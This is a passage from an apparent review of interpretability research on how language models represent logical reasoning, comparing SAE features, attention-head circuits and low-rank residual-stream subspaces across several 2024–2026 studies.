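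The language model can make up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needs three successes, so a feature that responded wrongly to just 6 per cent of the texts could be expected to fail. But for most features, counterexamples were easy to write and not just rare exceptions. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 features. The search ended after one round for 47 of them, which requires at least three successes in five attempts of each kind, and after two rounds for another 68.

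If the 248 features were a random sample from a much larger set, zero passes would still be compatible with about 1 in 80 features passing. Supporters of step features claim only a small number of them, such as 46 out of 65,536, so the result would not rule out their claim.

After the word-insertion test, Ma and colleagues ran the search only on context-dependent features, so they never reworded the reasoning for features that the inserted words had activated, even weakly. For those features, there is evidence that the words are enough to activate them, but not that the words are necessary.

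### Steering three features

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on Gemma-3-12B. They took the three features at layer 22 with the highest Cohen's d on mathematics traces and added each at twice its highest natural activation. With one worked example in the prompt, the unsteered model scored 26.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 37.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond.

| Feature added | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
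|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

The abstract describes these changes as minimal, but that is accurate only for feature 578. Feature 0 cut the AIME score from eight problems to three, and feature 1053 cut the GPQA score by almost two thirds.

The steered model's score of 13.6 per cent is oddly low, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing gives about 25 per cent. The model answered 27 of the 198 questions correctly, whereas guessing would get about 50. A model that picked letters at random would do that badly less than once in a thousand attempts. The steered model may often have failed to give a readable answer, in which case the score measures broken output rather than worse reasoning. A count of answers without a valid letter would show whether this happened.

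The experiment also lacks a control with random directions, so it is weak evidence that features track wording. It doesn't contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported, since those came from a different model and different features, which were selected for having the best scores. Ma and colleagues present the test as supplementary.

### Reasoning in general and single operations

The three criteria describe a feature for reasoning as a whole. Most people who look for logical features expect to find features for particular parts of reasoning instead, and even a perfect one could fail to meet the criteria.

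A feature that truly represents negation should be active on "The museum is not open on Mondays". That sentence contains no reasoning, so the search would record a false alarm. If the language model reworded "91 is not prime" as "91 is composite", it would remove the negation but keep the meaning. The feature should then become inactive, and the search would record a miss. After three false alarms and three misses, the language model would probably label the feature a confound.

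Feature 1171, one of the published cases, responds to words such as "need" and "can" together with connectives such as "if" and "until". One of its counterexamples is a recipe in which the dough gets a golden crust if the cook can wait. That recipe contains a real conditional, so a feature for "if P, then Q" should be active there. Feature 1171 is probably not such a feature, given the mixture of words that activate it, but this counterexample cannot show that.

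Some of the false alarms are also arguably reasoning. One text that strongly activated feature 14872 begins, "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", and continues with a search for the recommended pressure. Another is about working out what time to set on an alarm clock. Both are plans for finding something out, though neither is mathematics. Someone who thought the feature represented planning would count these texts as evidence for that view.

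The rewordings are harder to explain away, because a feature for a kind of step should remain active as long as the step is still there. But instructions to preserve a passage's meaning don't guarantee that a rewording keeps each step. One trace that activates feature 14872 divides 17 candies between two children, gets 8.5, and then corrects the result because nobody can hand out half a candy. A rewording of a problem with the same numbers goes straight to whole-number division and gets 8 with 1 left over. The answer is right, but the rewording no longer contains a correction, so a feature for correcting an earlier result should become inactive.

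The count of 0 out of 248 is strong evidence against features for reasoning as a whole, at least among the features that contrastive selection finds. It is weaker evidence against features for planning or checking, and almost no evidence against features for negation or implication. The descriptions in the appendix are more informative about those. A feature is a poor candidate for any logical concept if it is equally active on text about counting marbles and text about wiping a table, but inactive when the counting is described in other words.

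### Whether an accepted feature would pass

Ma and colleagues do not report running the search on a feature that researchers already accept as monosemantic, such as one for French text. This control would make their results easier to interpret. If the French feature passed and the reasoning features failed, the failures would reflect something particular to reasoning features. If the French feature also failed, the search might be too strict for any SAE feature.

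*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, a 2025 paper with the same first author, covers features of every kind. It reports that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore a feature's other meanings, and that sentences chosen to resemble the activating ones are more effective at proving the explanations wrong. A label such as "reflection" may therefore fail for the same reason as many labels unrelated to reasoning.

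Rewording affects other features too. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), a study of top-k SAEs, gives an example from ordinary news text in which a paraphrase replaces "favourite colour" with "most cherished color". One feature ranked 128th by activation on the original sentence and 205th on the paraphrase. Since a top-k SAE keeps only the highest-ranked features, a fall like this can switch a feature off although the meaning has hardly changed. But a feature ranked 128th was not among the strongest. The features that Ma and colleagues tested fell from some of their highest activations to under a twentieth of their peak, which this kind of instability doesn't easily explain.

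French is perhaps too easy a control, because wording largely defines it. A better control would be an abstract concept that people can express in many ways, such as flattery. Running the search on 20 features for such concepts would take no more compute than running it on one configuration of reasoning features.

### Short texts

Ma and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens, or about 50 words. That is enough for a negation or a short inference, but often too short to include both a check and the result it refers to, which the model may have written hundreds of tokens earlier. If a text includes the check but not the result, a feature that depends on both may never activate, and contrastive selection will then miss it.

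The paper describes the texts in the selection step as truncated, so this step may also favour the openings of traces. That would help explain why so many features in the appendix respond to phrases such as "First, I need to" and "My approach begins with", and why hardly any respond to backtracking. Repeating the experiment with pieces from the middle of long traces would test this.

### Limits, reception and a narrower test

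Despite the count of zero, Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion mainly to claims that a single, contrastively selected feature is monosemantic for reasoning. They leave open that a feature might respond to a cue and some aspect of reasoning together, or that many features might share the relevant information. They also accept that wording can be part of how a model expresses reasoning, and that features remain useful for steering whatever they represent. They recommend treating a contrast between two collections of text as a hypothesis and testing it with rewordings before naming the feature.

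The researchers whose features they criticise do not appear to have published a direct reply by October 2026. A survey from that month, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), treats the two sets of results as compatible. According to the survey, reasoning features can change a model's traces or strategies, while inserted cues and rewordings can cast doubt on whether those features represent abstract reasoning. This seems right but incomplete. Fang and colleagues' comparison between steering a feature and boosting its keywords is still the result that fits least well with the view that the features track only wording.

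In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang and colleagues applied their two kinds of edit to features for five specific relations: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction. Testing specific relations rather than reasoning in general avoids the main weakness of the three criteria. A true feature for conditional assumptions could pass this test even though it would be active on plenty of text that contains no extended reasoning.

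The poor results of the two ordinary SAEs on backtracking support the critics. But the SAE trained on whole passages did much better on the same model, so some of the dependence on wording may come from how ordinary SAEs divide up the text rather than how the model represents backtracking.

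## The view that inference is done by circuits of attention heads

The arguments about wording concern what a feature responds to at a particular token. A third group of researchers doubts that inference happens at any single token, because it is a process. To answer a logic question, a model has to find the relevant rule, gather the facts it mentions and draw a conclusion, and it takes these steps at different tokens and in different layers. These researchers think inference is carried out by circuits, which are sets of connected components that together perform one task, and that the main components are attention heads.

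Each attention layer contains several heads. At every token, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The share of attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$ (either $t$ itself or an earlier token) is

$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_r}}$$

where $q_t$ is the query at $t$ and $k_s$ is the key at $s$ (models also rescale the products first). The shares add up to 1. The head averages the values using these shares and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream at $t$. So queries and keys determine where a head reads from, and values determine what it copies.

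### Four kinds of head for one implication

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) traces how three models solve a small logic problem. In one version, the rules are "P or Q implies R" and "M implies N". The facts are that P is true, Q is false and M is true, and the model must find the truth value of R. The prompt starts with a few worked examples, so the model answers with a short proof that begins "P is true".

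Hong and colleagues studied the models just before they wrote the first letter of that proof. To write "P" rather than "Q" or "M", a model must already have found the right rule and the right fact. Whenever the models got an "or" problem wrong, their first letter was wrong.

The method, causal mediation analysis, measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through one component. Changing only the letter named in the question, from R to N, changes the correct first letter from P to M. The researchers ran the model on both prompts, then ran the original prompt again with one head's output replaced by its output from the altered prompt. If the model's preference for P over M drops sharply, information about which letter the question names must pass through that head.

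In Gemma-2-9B, this identified 13 heads. Replacing only a head's query or only its value then showed what kind of work it does. There are four kinds:

1. Rule-locating heads work at the R in the question and attend to the R in "P or Q implies R". One of them gives that letter over 85 per cent of its attention on average.
2. Rule-moving heads copy the result to the last token of the prompt, where the answer will begin. Replacing their values has a large effect and replacing their queries does not, so they always read from the same place and only the content changes.
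3. Fact-processing heads attend from the last token to the relevant fact, "P is true". One of them gives that sentence about 60 per cent of its attention within the problem.
4. Decision heads attend to the letter P itself, with about 80 per cent of their attention in the clearest case.

Another test swapped the order of the two rules. The swap doesn't change the answer, but a rule-locating head given keys from the other order should locate the wrong rule. The keys with the largest effects did belong to the rule-locating heads.

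To test whether the 13 heads are enough, Hong and colleagues fixed all the other heads, from the question onwards, to their outputs on the altered prompt. On a scale where 1 is the model's normal preference for P and −1 is an equally strong preference for M, the 13 heads alone produced 0.94. This fell to −0.97 without the rule-locating heads, −1.11 without the decision heads, −0.40 without the rule-moving heads and 0.17 without the fact-processing heads, so the fact-processing heads matter least.

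This is strong evidence for a look-up procedure, but the comparison can only detect components whose output depends on which letter the question names. MLP layers other than the first had little effect, but the comparison would have missed an MLP layer that did the same work for both questions.

The three models were similar but not identical, and they didn't all get the same problems.

| Model | Operators tested | Correct proofs (%) | Features of the circuit |
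|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | "or" | 70 | Reuses locating and decision heads later in the proof |
| Gemma-2-9B | "or" | 83 | Same reuse; fact-processing heads act mainly through decision heads |
| Gemma-2-27B | "and", "or" | 86 | Some fact-processing heads affect the output directly; extra heads for the operator |

The extra heads in the largest model attend to the words "and" and "or" in the rules, and they have a strong effect when the researchers swap one word for the other. The choice of word matters for the answer because, if the rule is "P and Q implies R", the relevant fact is that Q is false. These heads are the closest thing in this study to a unit for a logical operator, although attending to the word "or" is not the same as applying the operator.

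It is hard to say whether the smaller models lack such heads. They only had to solve "or" problems, and in the example above a model can find the right fact without reading the operator, by choosing whichever letter in the rule is true.

Hong and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers on the task. These were almost perfectly accurate, but their heads had less distinct roles. By the second layer, the residual stream contained part of the answer, whereas the large models did most of the computation after reaching the question. A transformer can therefore solve the problem without four separate kinds of head.

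### Suppressing the middle term

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), Kim, Valentino and Freitas studied a simpler inference in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the model should score C higher than B, the middle term that links the two premises. It does so 67 per cent of the time.

The circuit corrects an error. B has already followed the words "all A are", so some early heads push the model towards repeating B. Other heads respond to B's appearance in both premises. One head in layer 11 carries this information to the position of C and writes a signal there that lowers the score of B. Later heads, called mover heads, copy information from that position to the end of the prompt, and C then scores higher than B.

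Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of heads with their averages. Removing the circuit's heads in this way lowered performance, while keeping only those heads restored it completely. Both results held when they replaced the letters with numbers or "All A are B" with "Each A is B".

With real words, the circuit is still necessary but not always sufficient. It recovers much of the model's performance when the premises are true, as with men, humans and mortals, but not when they are false, as in "All people are blond". This suggests that heads outside the circuit also affect the answer.

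A further test changed only the subject, "men" or A, which shouldn't affect the model's preference for C over B. The average preference didn't change with letters, but with words it fell by 0.66, about three times the original preference. The standard deviation was 1.27, so the effect varied a lot between examples. Kim and colleagues interpret this as additional heads contaminating the circuit with world knowledge about the words.

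They also tested 15 valid forms of syllogism. The circuit was necessary and sufficient in the four forms where the model was at least 60 per cent accurate. All ten forms with a negative premise fell below that level, and accuracy on one of them was 4 per cent. The circuit therefore doesn't extend to syllogisms in general.

Similar suppression appears in larger GPT-2 models, two Pythia models and Llama-3.2-1B. Two Qwen2.5 models also suppress the middle term, but at the last token of the prompt. The mechanism is fairly common, but Kim and colleagues say it doesn't amount to an abstract logical rule.

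### More operators and longer deductions

Two studies from 2026 extend this work. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 11 rules of propositional logic, including double negation and De Morgan's laws. A typical problem states that A is true and B is false, then asks for the value of "not A or not B". The models had to answer "True" or "False" without writing any steps, even when a problem required an intermediate result.

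In all four models, disrupting the facts did most of its damage in early layers, disrupting the formula in middle layers, and disrupting the question in late layers. The order was the same when the formula came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the layout of the prompt. With harder rules, the models also relied more on the facts in late layers, which suggests that they use the facts again when earlier layers have not determined the answer.

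Chen and colleagues sorted attention heads into three groups: heads that attend to the commas between parts of the prompt, heads that gather information within a part, and heads that retrieve truth values. In Qwen3-14B, they measured the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Removing 64 retrieval heads lowered this difference by 0.74, while removing random heads outside the three groups raised it by 0.04.

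The control gave much less support in the other model families. Mistral-7B also lost a lot of accuracy when random heads were removed. Llama-3.1-8B started at only 60 per cent accuracy when the facts came first, and removing eight heads of any kind brought it to about the same low level as removing 64.

Even in the Qwen models, the control is less strict than it looks. Chen and colleagues chose heads partly by how much damage removing them caused, then drew the random heads from the rest. The result confirms that the chosen heads matter on new problems, but not that the three labels describe what those heads do. The labels also cover about a third of the heads in Qwen3-8B (370 of 1,152), so the circuit is not small.

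The study also doesn't establish where the model applies an operator. Its MLP layers have measurable effects, but Chen and colleagues don't know whether they store truth values, compute "and" and "or", or combine results at the end. An attention head can fetch the values of A and B, but another component may have to compute what follows from them.

In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) let models write out their steps. Each problem had between 8 and 18 facts and rules, such as "If K then U", and the prompt showed how to build up a list of known letters one rule at a time. Most of the uncertainty in each step came from choosing a known letter, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule.

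The researchers built pairs of prompts in which a changed fact or rule altered one of these choices. They ran the changed prompt while replacing one head's output with its output from the original prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring a single head's output in this way raised the probability of the original rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. Heads that read facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers than heads that made the choices.

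Removing about 3 per cent of heads reduced the accuracy of individual steps almost to zero in all four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and phi-4). Removing the same share of heads at random, averaged over three draws, did much less damage. The models still wrote in the right format, so broken output alone doesn't explain the failure.

The same heads also mattered on two established deduction benchmarks. Without them, phi-4 scored slightly below chance on both, with 44.6 per cent on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and 29.2 per cent on ProofWriter, which has three.

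However, removing all of these heads also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by substantially more than removing random ones, so the heads are not used only for deduction. Many of them also have several roles within deduction, which means a circuit can have a clear function even if its individual heads do not. For example, three heads in Llama each read facts, rules and the conditions of rules. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue call such heads polysemantic.

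### Valid conclusions by accident

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) shows how two ordinary copying circuits could produce valid conclusions without being circuits for logic. The first, which other researchers found in GPT-2, completes "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" by suppressing the name that has occurred twice and outputting the other one. The second continues a repeated phrase, so "Harry" leads to "Potter" if "Harry Potter" occurred earlier.

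Given the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,", the first circuit outputs "Sam" because "Ann" occurs twice. The second circuit continues with "made dinner" because those words followed "Sam" earlier in the prompt. Together, they produce the valid conclusion "Sam made dinner".

If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same two circuits still produce "Ann had lunch". This inference is invalid, because Sam might have made dinner even if Ann didn't have lunch.

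Chan and colleagues gave 7,600 pairs of such prompts to 13 base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Most models usually gave the predicted continuation for both the valid and the invalid argument. One small Gemma model mostly avoided the invalid conclusion, but only because it made other mistakes, such as changing the tense or mixing up who did what. The models behaved as the copying account predicts, but the experiment examined only their outputs, so it does not show that these two circuits are responsible.

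The syllogism study is the most vulnerable to this objection. Its circuit suppresses a repeated letter and copies the remaining one, much as the circuit for "Mary" does with names. The argument "Some A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are C" has its letters in the same places but is invalid, since some pets can be dogs and some dogs can be brown without any pet being brown. If the circuit also outputs C here, it isn't sensitive to validity, but Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms.

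Another problem is that the scoring of the original syllogism counts C as right and B as wrong, even though "All A are B" also follows from the premises, because it is one of them. Both answers are valid, so the score separates new conclusions from repeated premises, not valid answers from invalid ones.

Simple copying explains the implication circuit less well. When the question changes from R to N, the right letter changes from P to M even though the rules and facts stay the same, so the model has to look up the rule. But it could do this without tracking the direction of the implication. A useful test would reverse the rule to "R implies P or Q", which leaves R undetermined, and check whether the same heads still select "P is true" as if it settled the question.

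The two 2026 studies are less open to this objection. A model cannot produce the answer "True" or "False" by copying a name, and in nearly all of Chen and colleagues' pairs, changing a fact changes the answer. In the longer deductions, known letters can appear as the conclusions of rules as well as their conditions, so a model that applied a rule backwards would get the step wrong. This makes it harder to explain the high damage from removing the chosen heads by accidental validity.

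### Does a circuit belong to its task?

A circuit that one task needs may also be needed by other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured two properties besides necessity. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of the task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, and five models. For each example, an automatic method scored all components and kept the top 10 per cent. A component belonged to the task's circuit $S$ if it appeared in at least half of these individual circuits $C_i$. Consistency is the average share of an individual circuit that the task's circuit covers:

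$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If one example's circuit has 20 components and 17 of them are in $S$, that example contributes 0.85. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani took the accuracy lost when they removed a task's own circuit and subtracted the average accuracy lost when they removed each of the other five tasks' circuits.

| Parts of the circuit | Median reuse (%) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
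|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9 | 29.4 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but have almost no specificity. Circuits of neurons are specific, but a different set of neurons appears for nearly every example. A second scoring method gave the same overall pattern, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points.

Boolean logic is an especially difficult case for this view. The same circuit of heads and blocks recurred across examples, but removing it did little more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same types. Recurrence across examples therefore doesn't guarantee that the model needs those components for logic.

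The circuit that researchers find also depends on their method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

These results limit what a claim about a "logic circuit" can mean, but they don't refute the head circuits above. Li and Subramani's circuits include whole MLP blocks, which probably contribute to many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks. Hong and colleagues compared prompts that differed in a single letter and tested the role of each kind of head. Removing their 13 heads during addition or a translation task would show whether this more careful method finds something specific to logic.

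### Room for single features

Most of these studies treated an attention head as the smallest unit and did not look for single features, so they cannot rule them out. A rule-locating head works because its query matches a key, and an SAE feature could represent what the query and key have in common, such as the identity of the letter R. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied attention patterns rather than the vectors the heads read and write. Other researchers search those vectors for a small subspace of the residual stream that represents logic.

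Li and Subramani built circuits from SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. The features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. So even when features matter for a task, different ones usually matter for different examples. This is evidence against the idea that a single feature carries out every instance of a logical operation, but it comes from one small model, and Li and Subramani call it preliminary.

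The circuit studies provide little evidence about checking or backtracking. GPT-2 had to supply one word, Chen and colleagues' models answered immediately, and Hong and colleagues examined only the first letter of a proof. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue studied written steps, but in a form set by the prompt. None of these experiments included a trace in which a model stops, writes "wait" and corrects itself. Researchers have reported most of the single features for reasoning in traces of that kind.

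## The view that logic occupies a subspace

Attention heads move information between tokens, but the residual stream holds it. Some researchers therefore look for logic in a subspace of the residual stream. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions, so a rank-1 subspace is a line and a rank-2 subspace is a plane. This view is compatible with circuits, since heads could compute a result and a subspace could then carry it to later layers.

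The strongest evidence comes from *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, September 2026). Kean had earlier helped to identify a network in the human brain that specialises in formal reasoning and is separate from the language network. Kean and Boix-Adsera investigate whether language models have a similar division.

### Keeping a subspace and removing it

A minimal viable subspace is the subspace of lowest rank that preserves a model's performance on a task when researchers remove everything outside it. Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector at one token, and $\mu$ the average vector at that layer over neutral text that appears in none of the tasks. The columns of the matrix $U$ are $k$ directions of length 1, all at right angles. To keep only the subspace, Kean and Boix-Adsera replace $h$ with

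$$h' = \mu + UU^{\top}(h - \mu)$$

This keeps the part of $h - \mu$ that lies in the subspace and sets everything else to its average. To remove the subspace instead, they use

$$h' = \mu + (I - UU^{\top})(h - \mu)$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), and $h - \mu$ is (5, 0). The component along that direction is 3, so keeping only the subspace leaves (1.8, 2.4) and removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4). Kean and Boix-Adsera apply one of these changes at every token of the prompt and let the later layers run normally. They keep only the subspace to test whether it is sufficient for the task, and remove it to test whether it is necessary.

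To find $U$, they leave the model's weights fixed and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(U) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_U(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

$p$ gives the normal model's probabilities for the next token after prompt $x$, and $p_U$ gives the probabilities when only the subspace remains. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the normal model gives the answer "1" probability 1 and the restricted model gives "1" and "2" probability 1/2 each, the divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss doesn't use the correct answers, so training preserves the model's own predictions, including its mistakes.

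Kean and Boix-Adsera trained subspaces of several ranks at 15 depths in each model and looked for the smallest rank that worked. This gives only an upper bound on the rank needed, because training can miss a smaller subspace that works. In Qwen3-8B, one coordinate accounts for 99.98 per cent of the variation from layer 6 onwards, and the training loss stalled near 0.69 at layers 6 to 14. Forcing the subspace to include two particular coordinates lowered the loss at layer 6 from about 0.67 to 0.0034. The smallest rank found falls with depth in both models, but the difficulty of training could explain part of that trend.

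### Four forms of conditional argument

Each test item has a rule, a fact and a conclusion. The model must answer 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. There are four standard forms, shown here for the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink".

| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool | The desk is pink | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool | The desk is not pink | No |
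| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink | The desk is cool | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink | The desk is not cool | Yes |

Modus ponens and affirming the consequent use the same if-then rule but swap the fact and the conclusion. This makes them close to a minimal pair for validity. The syllogism study of GPT-2 had no such pair.

Each form also has a version with a negated rule, such as "If the desk is cool, then it is not pink". Combining these eight conditions with 48 sets of content, 14 sentence templates and two vocabularies gives 10,752 items. Kean and Boix-Adsera dropped 32 in which a noun and a verb had the same stem. Half of the remaining 10,720 are valid.

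The templates express the rule in quite different ways, including "All trains are clean" and "Being little guarantees that the cube is yellow". Training excluded three templates, including one about sets ("The set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts"). The second vocabulary is made up of pronounceable nonsense words. The three test sets, of 256 items each, use new content, the three excluded templates and the nonsense words.

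The wording still gives some clue to validity. If the negated items express a double negation as a plain statement, the conclusion contains a negation in three of the four valid conditions but only one of the four invalid ones. Checking the conclusion for "not" could then give the right answer 75 per cent of the time, but both models do much better.

### One or two directions out of thousands

The main results come from a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, which has 3,840. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on the three test sets was 99, 97 and 97 per cent before any change. It was 99, 96 and 96 per cent with only the subspace kept. With the subspace removed, it fell to 51, 50 and 51 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

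Removing the subspace had little effect on performance in most of the control tasks. These included general-knowledge questions from MMLU, remembering words from a list, one-digit multiplication and a version of the Stroop test, in which the model must name the ink colour of a word that may itself name another colour. The model's predictions for ordinary text also barely changed. Keeping only the subspace reduced performance on the control tasks to chance or below and badly disrupted the text predictions.

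This is much better evidence of selectivity than Nguyen, Dang and Inoue had for their attention heads, whose removal also lowered MMLU scores.

Multi-step deduction is the exception among the controls. It was tested with PrOntoQA, which gives rules about invented categories and asks questions such as whether Hannah is a snick. Removing the subspace lowered scores, which suggests that it matters for more than the single-step task Kean and Boix-Adsera used to find it. Keeping only the subspace also lowered scores, which suggests that longer deductions need information from outside it. Qwen3-8B scored only 73.6 per cent on PrOntoQA before any change, so its score could not fall much further.

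In an earlier version of the same task, every question whose answer was "false" named a category that appeared nowhere in the premises, so checking whether the category's name appeared there would have been enough to answer all 800 questions correctly. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8 per cent on that version, but its score on the corrected version suggests that much of its apparent deduction had been word matching.

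The MMLU set also includes questions on formal logic, logical fallacies and logical reading comprehension. Kean and Boix-Adsera call these the sharpest tests of generalisation in the set, but the reported accuracy is an average over 59 sources, only three of which concern logic. Separate scores for those three would show whether the subspace matters for logic other than short conditional arguments.

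### What a single direction carries

When the rank is 1, the later layers receive only one number at each token, the position along the direction. This comes close to a single-concept feature for validity. But the direction differs from a neuron because it can combine thousands of coordinates. It differs from an SAE feature because its value can be negative and because training selected it for its effect on one task rather than for sparse reconstruction. To call it monosemantic, researchers would need to record its value on many kinds of text. The control tasks show only that those tasks don't need the direction, which could still be active during them.

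The low rank is also less surprising because the task has two possible answers and the loss only compares predictions for the first token of the reply. Once a model has decided between two answers, one direction may be enough to carry the decision for any such task. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest applying the method to other tasks as a next step. If the Stroop test had its own rank-1 subspace, the low rank would be better evidence about two-choice questions than about logic.

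The subspace may therefore carry the verdict but not the steps that led to it. The layers before the intervention run as usual and can use the full residual stream to match the fact to the rule. Probes support this reading. They identified which half of the rule the fact concerned, whether the fact affirmed or denied it, and whether the argument was valid, with almost perfect accuracy by layer 21 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 in Gemma-4-12B. The models had probably done much of the reasoning by the layers with the main results.

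Rank 1 doesn't even guarantee that the direction represents validity. The direction could instead carry a score that gives an argument one point if its fact is about the rule's condition, and another if the fact affirms the part of the rule it is about. Modus ponens scores 2, the two invalid forms score 1, and modus tollens scores 0. Later layers could treat 2 and 0 as valid and 1 as invalid, so a direction that carried only this score would pass both tests. In a two-dimensional plot of the subspace, Qwen3-8B's valid and invalid arguments fall on opposite sides of a line, but Gemma-4-12B's arguments form clusters that match the four forms. Gemma's subspace may therefore represent the form of the argument, with later layers computing whether it is valid.

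Another possibility is that the direction only controls whether the model writes "1" or "2". To test this, Kean and Boix-Adsera gave the models the same two-choice MMLU questions labeled 1 and 2 and labeled A and B. At the last layer they tested in Qwen3-8B, removing the logic subspace reduced accuracy to zero with the labels 1 and 2 but had no effect with A and B. At that depth, the subspace controls the digits and has little to do with logic. In Gemma-4-12B, removing it at the last layer lowered accuracy with both kinds of label, but more with digits.

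Removing the subspace at the middle layers leaves MMLU answers intact even with the labels 1 and 2, so the subspace can't be a general channel for writing digits at those layers. It may still be closely tied to digits. Keeping a single direction also discards most of the instruction that 1 means valid, yet Gemma-4-12B still writes the right digit, so the remaining numbers must be enough for the later layers to produce it. Since every item pairs 1 with "valid", the experiment can't separate "this argument is valid" from "the answer to this argument is 1". Reversing the labels, or asking for A and B in the logic task, would separate them.

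Both models ran in non-thinking mode and judged one inference at a time without writing any steps. Kean and Boix-Adsera chose this setup because they regard a single conditional inference as a basic component of reasoning. No one yet knows whether a model reuses the same subspace at each step of a long trace.

They also propose comparing the logic subspace with the J-space, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues described in July 2026. The J-space is a sparse set of representations that a model can put into words. According to Kean and Boix-Adsera's summary, models need it for flexible but not routine inference. A one-step conditional could involve either kind. If the logic subspace lies outside the J-space, the model might be judging these arguments by a separate, more automatic route.

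### Validity and plausibility

A direction can control whether a model judges an argument valid and still respond to something other than validity. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models on 1,280 syllogisms, half with factually true conclusions and half with false ones. One valid argument with a false conclusion is "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Some dogs are cats".

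Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61 per cent of those with a false conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the cause in the residual stream at the last token before the answer. They computed one difference-of-means direction for the model's verdicts on validity and another for its verdicts on whether single statements were true. At late layers, adding or subtracting the validity direction reversed nearly all of the model's verdicts.

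The validity and truth directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models. The directions for harmless versus harmful requests and for broader versus narrower terms had cosines with the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13. At some late layers, the truth direction could also reverse verdicts on validity, and vice versa. A single direction can therefore be enough to control verdicts on validity without being monosemantic for validity.

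Written reasoning greatly reduced the bias. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its steps, it accepted 93 per cent of the valid arguments with false conclusions. Across the models, however, the two directions remained about as similar as before, so the improvement probably came from the steps that led to the verdict rather than from a change in how the models represented it.

Kean and Boix-Adsera's test items for the logic subspace barely vary in plausibility. Nobody knows in advance whether some desk is pink, and statements with nonsense words are neither plausible nor implausible. The items therefore test validity without interference from plausibility, but they can't show whether the subspace would also respond to the truth or falsity of a statement. Removing the subspace while the models judge single statements would be a simple way to find out.

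### Subspaces from proofs and other formats

Other studies find larger subspaces by comparing different ways of writing the same reasoning. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, gave models each proof in both English and symbols. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each version. They found the 32 directions along which the English and symbolic averages correlated most strongly.

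These models, unlike those in the conditional task, wrote out their reasoning. Fang, Thai and Lei amplified the part of each token's vector that lay in the subspace at one layer. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 11 percentage points across five models and four sets of logic problems. In a separate PrOntoQA test, Qwen3-4B, a model specialised for reasoning, improved from 87.2 to 93.2 per cent. Random directions gave no consistent gain in Llama-3.1-8B, and that model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, hardly changed.

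It is less clear that these 32 directions represent logic. Two proofs of the same claim mention the same individuals and properties, so a method based on correlations will also find directions for the subject of the proof. Consistent with this, the vectors for tokens that name individuals and concepts had the largest share of their length in the subspace, and those for negations and quantifiers had less. But some of the directions responded mainly to quantifiers or negations, and others to connectives and phrases that introduce a conclusion.

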